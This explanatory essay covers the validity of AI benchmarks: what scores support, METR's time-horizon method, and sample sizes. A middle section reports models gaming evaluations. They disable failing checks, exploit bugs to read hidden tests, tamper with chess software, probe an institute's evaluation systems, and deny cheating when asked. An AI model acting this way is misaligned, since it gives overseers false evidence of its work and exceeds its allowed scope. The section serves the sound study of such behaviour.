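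These findings suggest that a high score on the medical exam could reflect general skill with multiple-choice questions as much as medical ability. A researcher could test this by giving many models the medical exam, a set of written medical cases and a multiple-choice law exam. If the medical exam ranks the models more like the law exam than like the written cases, it is a poor measure of medical reasoning. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of overall ability, which can make distinct skills look like one, just as height and vocabulary increase together as children grow.

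### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark makers justify their tests. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not test the abilities of language models, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers selected 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

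The review ends with eight recommendations, and the table applies each of them to the medical exam.

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found | What the makers of a medical exam benchmark could do |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested | State whether the target is recall of facts, diagnosis or both |
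| Measure only that | 21.1% required a structured output format | Check that models do not lose marks for layout |
| Use representative questions | 12.3% relied only on readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part | Sample across specialties and across common and rare diseases |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources | Explain what questions written for students leave out |
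| Prepare for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data | No overall figure | Keep some questions secret and test for memorised answers |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | Publish a margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | No overall figure | Find out whether models fail on the medicine or on the wording |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% gave some evidence | Explain how the questions relate to medical work |

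Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, to show how a borrowed exam can mislead. Its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model handles large numbers. A medical exam may have a similar bias if its writers choose cases with one clearly correct answer.

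The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and everything since 2024. It mostly counts what authors reported, and a paper that omits a margin of error can still describe a good test. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement overstates one result by saying that around half of the benchmarks lacked clear definitions of abstract ideas. The paper's figure is for definitions that experts dispute, which can still be clear.

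Even a well-documented benchmark can be hard to check if evaluators publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends that they publish each model's response to every question, and offers a collection of more than 10.7 million responses as a start. A total of 95% on the medical exam doesn't show whether the 50 errors are scattered across all subjects or all concern drug doses, which would alarm a hospital pharmacist.

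### Matching the evidence to the claim

Most of Bean and colleagues' advice is for people who build benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues address people who already have a score and want to know what they can claim. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and then whether the test measured it. If the test measured something else, they ask whether the result predicts what is claimed directly or only through an intermediate construct.

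The main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose someone claims only that a model answers such questions accurately. The test measures exactly this, so the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subjects well (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). If the claim is about scientific questions in general, the evaluator also needs evidence of criterion validity, meaning that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in real graduate exams.

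A claim about general reasoning also needs construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues find the evidence for this insufficient, because a model could score well on GPQA through memorised knowledge. They also consider consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score, for example by replacing staff with unsuitable software. An imperfect benchmark can still support a narrow claim, so GPQA need not be discarded for failing to measure reasoning.

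Salaudeen and colleagues also consider the step from GPQA to medical diagnosis. An evaluator would have to connect GPQA scores to scientific reasoning, scientific reasoning to medical reasoning, and medical reasoning to correct diagnoses. A medical exam covers the right subject, but its questions usually lay out the relevant facts, while a doctor has to get them from the patient. Experiments with people who use chatbots for medical advice test this difference directly.

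Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to machine learning. They write an inference from a benchmark as

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measurement, *A* is the set of assumptions and *I* is the conclusion. The researcher states *I*, works out which assumptions would justify it, gathers evidence about them, and narrows *I* if the evidence is too weak. Their example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Computer vision researchers treated falling error rates on ImageNet as progress in image classification generally, which takes three steps.

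The first step is from the test photographs to new photographs of the same kind. The measured error is the average over the test set, and the researcher uses it to estimate the expected error, which is the average over the whole population. This works if the model is independent of the test data, the test data are a random sample from the population, and the sample is large enough. For the medical exam, the standard error of the 95% score is

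√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.6% to 96.4%. The interval is narrow, but it covers only sampling error. If the model saw the questions in training, asking more of them will not help.

The second step is from ImageNet to other sets of photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019 by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Other researchers have since found the same pattern with different image collections.

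The last step, from benchmarks to the task itself, depends on whether the scoring reflects success at that task. ImageNet's official scoring let a program make five guesses and gave full credit if one was correct. A program that guessed "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer received full credit, while one whose guesses included two other breeds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier, but not a miniature schnauzer, received none.

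Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but not about how often those models will be wrong elsewhere. If medical exams work the same way, a hospital could use them to choose between two models. To decide whether to use either model, the hospital needs the models' error rates on its own patients.

| Claim based on the 950 correct answers | Further evidence it needs |
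|---|---|
| About 95% on new questions of the same kind | Signs that the model had not seen the questions, and a random sample of them |
| Similar results in other formats | Scores on other exams and on written answers about cases |
| Good at medical reasoning | An account of what medical reasoning is, and scores that agree with other tests of it more than with unrelated tests |
| Accurate diagnosis of patients | Results on a representative group of real patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed |
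| Suitable for deciding who sees a doctor first | Outcomes with and without the system, the cost of its errors, results for different groups of patients, and effects on the rest of the hospital |

### Estimating an ability from many scores

If no single benchmark measures an ability well, a researcher can try to estimate it from many benchmarks at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways of doing this and proposes a third.

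Psychologists use latent factor models, which in their simplest form are

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's benchmark scores and *f* is a shorter list of unobserved abilities. *L* is a table of numbers, called loadings, that show how strongly each ability affects each score, and *e* is the error specific to each benchmark. If two medical benchmarks load heavily on the same ability and a geography benchmark does not, this is both convergent and discriminant evidence. The error term matters because a model may lose marks on a benchmark only because the instructions are odd.

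Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict performance from the size of a model or the amount of computing used to train it. For benchmarks, a common form is

score = σ(α + β log *c*)

where *c* is the training computation and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A version from 2024, the observational scaling law, replaces computation with a few abilities. It obtains these by principal component analysis, a technique that compresses many scores into a few combinations while keeping as much of the variation between models as possible. The technique has no error term, so a model's trouble with one benchmark's odd instructions counts as part of its ability.

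Kearns argues that researchers who use either method mistake a model's size for its ability. He applied both methods to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar factor as a general ability.

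Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores:

abilities = *w* log *n* + error

transformed scores = *L* × abilities + error

Here *n* is the number of parameters and *w* determines how strongly each ability depends on size. The transformation makes the relation between abilities and scores S-shaped and allows for lucky guesses. The model's three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns associates the first with counting and simple parsing, the second with sarcasm and judgments about causes, and the third with keeping track of several objects.

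The advantage over the older methods is less clear than Kearns suggests. Adding size lowered the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743, an improvement on a measure that rewards close fit and penalises complexity. But it also raised the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, from 0.062 to 0.068. The dominant factor also disappeared when Kearns transformed the scores without adding size, leaving three main factors with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change seems to come from the S-shaped curve rather than from separating size from ability.

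Kearns also withheld each set of questions in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the best models' results on the withheld set. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for size alone. The structured capabilities model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from one set, on sequences of events in time.

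All 19 sets used multiple-choice questions, so the experiment did not test whether the estimated abilities predict performance in other formats. Similarly, combining ten medical exams would reduce the influence of any one exam's peculiarities, but not the influence of a fault that all ten share. If every exam gives the model a tidy summary of the case, the estimate of its medical ability will include its skill with tidy summaries. To separate the two, a researcher would have to add tests in which the model questions a patient or works from disorganised hospital records.

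## When a recorded success counts as one

The inferences from the medical exam were based on the assumption that the model had earned its 950 correct answers. A recorded success is false when a run passes but the model did not do what the testers wanted to measure. The model may have seen the answer in its training data, the grader may have accepted a wrong answer, the task may have been broken, or the model may have exploited a weakness in the test. These faults overlap, since the weakness a model exploits is often a grader that accepts wrong answers.

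### Leaked answers

Developers seldom let outsiders search a model's training data, so testers rely on indirect signs that the model has memorised the answers. They can reword the questions, or write new ones of the same kind, and see whether the score falls. A lower score suggests memorisation, but the new questions may also be harder. Preventing memorisation is easier than detecting it, which is why Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses private test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

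A model with web access can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and notes that it can affect even benchmarks published after the model's release. CAISI's *Background* to the problem reports that when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked the website that hosted many of its benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. That experiment measures only the effect of looking up answers, because blocking a website doesn't remove answers the models memorised in training.

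### Wrong graders and broken tasks

Programming benchmarks usually score an answer by running it. On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair a real fault in open-source software, and the repair counts if the software then passes a fixed set of tests. CAISI looked for repairs that passed but would clearly not work in practice. It found five, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which in one case disabled the check that was failing. Hamin and Edelman, who summarise the project for the agency, report that such passes made up at least 0.2% of all runs, but for o4-mini alone the rate was 1% (five of 498).

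A grader can also be wrong when the model has done nothing unusual, as when a scoring program could not handle the new layout of GPT-4's code. Testers can check a grader by giving it solutions they already know to be right or wrong. In January, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, removed 15 of its 170 software tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a task that was easy to exploit or errors in the scoring. These changes affected nearly a third of the tasks, but the number of false passes those tasks had caused could be much smaller.

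A broken task more often causes evaluators to miss an ability than to credit one that isn't there, because nobody can pass it honestly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking task that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model under test kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

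Any recorded pass on an unsolvable task must be false, so testers can use such tasks to measure cheating. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated on them in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its own tests, and thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal.

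### Exploited tests

Not all testers define cheating the same way. AISI counts actions outside the scope of a task or against its rules. CAISI also counts solutions that break no stated rule but defeat the purpose of the test, because they make the score misleading however the model interpreted the rules. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

Measured rates of false passes vary widely. In CAISI's older records, models found the answer online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. Hamin and Edelman report that on another security benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs passed because the model crashed the target server by brute force instead of exploiting the specified flaw. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found a much higher rate. The models passed 41.5% of runs on average but solved only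 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes were false. That is about 15% of all runs, the basis CAISI uses for its percentages.

The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when Kouremetis gave the models a list of forbidden actions and warned them that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more with the added instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

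All such rates depend on someone noticing the cheating. CAISI gives the record of each run to several AI reviewers, which rate their confidence that the model cheated on a scale from 1 to 10. CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. The reviewers were more reliable when they also had CAISI's information about the intended solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: an AI judge, extra tests that the model never sees, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the extra tests added very little.

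Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI combines an AI monitor with manual review to detect cheating, and still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended on how cheating was treated. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI also provided a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

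METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood this review to cover only confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. It used some exploits to get information about hidden tests and another to find source code that contained the expected answer.

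| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model does a task as required, which is what an employer would want to know. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass by any means, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is well beyond the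 range in which METR considers estimates from its tasks reliable.

Dropping the runs in which a model cheated seems the fairest choice, but it works only if enough other runs remain at every task length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's revised set take people eight hours or more, and on several of the most informative long tasks, dropping the runs with cheating left no data. This approach matches Harding and Sharadin's advice to discard outputs in which a model was not trying to do the task.

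Long tasks matter most for a strong model because they show where its success rate falls to 50%. Without them, METR has to extend the curve from shorter tasks that the model usually passes, and a slight change in the curve's slope can move the 50% point by hundreds of hours. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate is also too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult, because the remaining runs then come disproportionately from tasks it finds easy.

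METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The decision about how to count cheating changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating. METR also believes that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It instead used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not fully automate AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

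### What a shortcut is evidence of

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told OpenAI's o3 to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than the model. Ward (2026) says in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 never won a normal game, but tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs. It won some of these games by changing the stored position of the pieces. These wins are not evidence that o3 plays chess well, but they may be evidence of something else.

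To tamper with the game, the model had to find out how the software stored it and what change would produce a win. People who test computer security do similar work. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the best explanation of such a run is that the model was aiming at a recorded win. If it reliably gets one, it has the ability to do so, at least in this environment. A tester who only marks the run as a failure loses this information, which could matter a great deal to anyone who relies on software controls to restrain the model.

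A sceptic could answer that a shortcut often reveals more about the test than about the model. Disabling a check, as o4-mini did, can take a one-line code change. CAISI found that even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could crash a server to pass a task, and that several models independently found the loopholes in the same few tasks. Once someone fixes the loophole, the success disappears, even though the model hasn't changed. The model may also have seen similar loopholes in training, in which case it is repeating a trick rather than discovering one.

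Each answer is right in some cases, depending on how difficult the shortcut was. A successful exploit is evidence of a lower bound on the model's ability to find and use weaknesses of that kind, and the bound is low if the weakness was obvious. To claim more, a tester would have to fill in the five fields again for a population of environments with comparable weaknesses and run the model on a sample of them.

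What counts as a shortcut also depends on the claim. Copying a published repair on SWE-bench Verified is a shortcut if the claim is about fixing new faults, which have no published repair to copy. But looking up the solution is good practice when somebody has already solved the problem. Similarly, an attacker who only wants a server offline does not care which flaw brings it down. The crashes should not count as successes at exploiting the specified flaw, but they are evidence of a much cruder ability to disrupt a server.

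### Comparing systems that cheat at different rates

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than fooling a grader as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

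GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. When cheating rates differ this much, models with equal scores on some other benchmark may have unequal abilities. Suppose two models each pass 60% of a set of tasks, and a review finds cheating in 1% of one model's passes and half of the other's. Their success rates without cheating are 59.4% and 30%. CAISI observes that a loophole in effect penalises models that follow the instructions.

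However, subtracting Gray Swan's rates from a score would not correct it, because the rates come from different tasks and measure how often a model cheats, not how often it passes by cheating. Anyone comparing two scores needs a review of the runs that produced them.

An agent's cheating rate also depends on its setup, and its teammates' behavior can change the rate drastically. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A low cheating rate for a model working alone is therefore weak evidence that agents in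 a team will rarely cheat.

Some of the differences in the tracker may be due to chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

### How many tasks and runs a difference needs

Chance affects a score in two ways. The testers used some tasks and not others, and a system may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating the runs reduces only the second source of error. If two systems each attempt the same *n* tasks *k* times, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

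√((*v* + *r*/*k*) / *n*)

where *v* is the variance, from task to task, of the true gap between the systems, and *r* is the variance that chance adds when each system runs once.

Suppose a developer states that its system is 5 percentage points better than a rival. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the systems are equal. The difference then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Let *v* be 0.0225, which means that the gap typically varies by 15 points around its average, and let *r* be 0.3. Both values are invented but plausible. With one run per task, the tester needs

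*n* = 2.8² × (0.0225 + 0.3) / 0.05² ≈ 1,010 tasks

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,010 | about 1,010 |
| 5 | about 260 | about 1,300 |
| 20 | about 120 | about 2,400 |
| unlimited | about 70 | unlimited |

For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are more informative than repeats. But long tasks are expensive to write, so testers often repeat the ones they have. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI ran each of five models 475 times in its study of cheating. Under the same assumptions, 475 runs would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 7 points if each run used a different task. If the runs repeated a smaller set of tasks, the gap would have to be larger to be detected as reliably.

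Well-known comparisons have relied on far fewer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. With one run per task, 14 tasks can reliably reveal only gaps of more than 40 points, and repeated runs cannot lower that threshold below about 11 points. METR's estimates also use results from shorter and longer tasks, so they are less fragile than a comparison based on those 14 tasks alone. However, they treat the human working time for each task as known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

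## Task length as a measure of capability

METR orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and rates an AI agent (a model running in a scaffold) by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A benchmark score of 70%, by contrast, is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are, and a benchmark that is difficult one year is often easy the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 13 models released since 2019, and reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months.

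### From timed experts to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor. Software scores every task.

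METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. For tasks without a reliable measured time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data and reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite have lengths set in one of these two ways.

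According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, separate from the scored tasks. They then run the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and the amount of text the model may process. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

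P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

METR chooses *h* and β separately for each agent so that the curve matches its successes and failures as closely as possible. Each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty crossword puzzles do not dominate the result. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The larger β is, the more abruptly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight.

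To obtain a confidence interval, METR redraws the task families, tasks and runs at random many times and repeats the calculation.

### The distance between 50% and 80%

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*. METR (2026) writes it as

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a convenient example because tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both of METR's original figures for it: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the steepness of the curve:

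25/137 = (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.81

With this value, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. An employer who requires 90% reliability would have to restrict it to tasks of up to about nine minutes. The same curve could therefore support both a headline about a "two-hour" model and a warning that the model is reliable for less than ten minutes.

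The gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The formula also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

Writing for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Kwa also writes that readers often misinterpret the results, overstate their precision and draw conclusions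 that the evidence does not fully support.

"Serial" excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

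The horizon does not cover all intellectual work either. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so an agent's result on software is weak evidence of its horizon for negotiating a contract.

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, so its human times are those of a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't already know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's eight-hour task in 27 to 96 minutes, so an agent that can replace eight hours of a newcomer's work might save an experienced employee less than an hour.

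People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks that take a minute or longer. METR calculates a task's length from the successful attempts only, so an agent's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks should not be compared with a human success rate of 100%.

### Always, never and sometimes

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and the success rate on individual tasks can vary widely. In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

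Other agents show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated runs of 26 AI systems and found that all runs of a task agreed in 83% of cases. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, all runs would agree in about 60% of cases.

These findings bear on a simple theory of why agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate is then

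P(success) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, that failing at any link ruins the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

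The table compares this theory with METR's curve, using GPT-5's original figures.

| Success rate | Task length, METR's curve | Task length, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 25% | 8.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 10% | 34 hours | 7.6 hours |

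If every task had the same failure rate per minute, all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 3% to 7% of tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5's runs all had the same outcome on about two-thirds of these tasks. This rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but not a weaker version of the theory in which each task could have its own constant rate. Ord allowed for this in a footnote, saying that some tasks may be easier per minute than others.

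Such a mixture changes the shape of the overall curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The average success rate is 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving only 13% on 16-hour tasks. At these lengths nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

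### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026 because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, whose shape depends on a number *k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every AI model, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

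This conclusion does not follow from the curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls during each task or stays constant within tasks but differs between them. For METR's type of curve, constant rates remain possible whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon. Even a failure rate that rises during each task could produce the same curve if tasks varied enough.

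Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. Suppose that tasks differ in difficulty but the failure rate changes in the same way during each of them. Zhao shows that the chance of two runs both succeeding on a task of length *t* then equals the chance of one run succeeding on a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. With a constant failure rate, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task, and the 50% horizon for four successes out of four is a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. This corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means that the failure rate rises during a task. The same data thus give a *k* of 0.6 if the analyst assumes that tasks of equal length are equally difficult, and 1.6 if the analyst allows their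 difficulty to differ.

Even the second figure relies on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of arithmetic in which every step can be checked. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. In later experiments, Zhao found that most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

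Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But METR's tasks each have only one length, and results recorded only at the end of a task are usually not enough to test the assumption. A manager deciding whether to inspect an agent's work after the first hour or the seventh would need records of when runs went wrong.

Estimates of the task length that systems can handle with very high reliability are also uncertain. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. The curves nearly match where there are many tasks and diverge where there are few, which is another reason to distrust any estimate of the 99% horizon.

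### Longer tasks and a faster trend

As models improved, METR ran short of tasks long enough to make them fail. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised task suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Only five of the 31 had measured human completion times, and the rest had estimates.

Changing the tasks changed the results even for models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these shifts to the choice of tasks and to chance, and a smaller share to new software for running the tests. The estimated trend became steeper because horizons rose for recent models and fell for older ones.

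| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changes because METR did not retest the oldest models and kept their original estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it added them without a rigid rule for what belongs in the suite. In terms of the five fields, the population of cases is specified only by a list of tasks, and changing the list changes what the horizon measures.

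By May 2026 even the revised suite was too easy. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements with its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours. Two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were above that limit.

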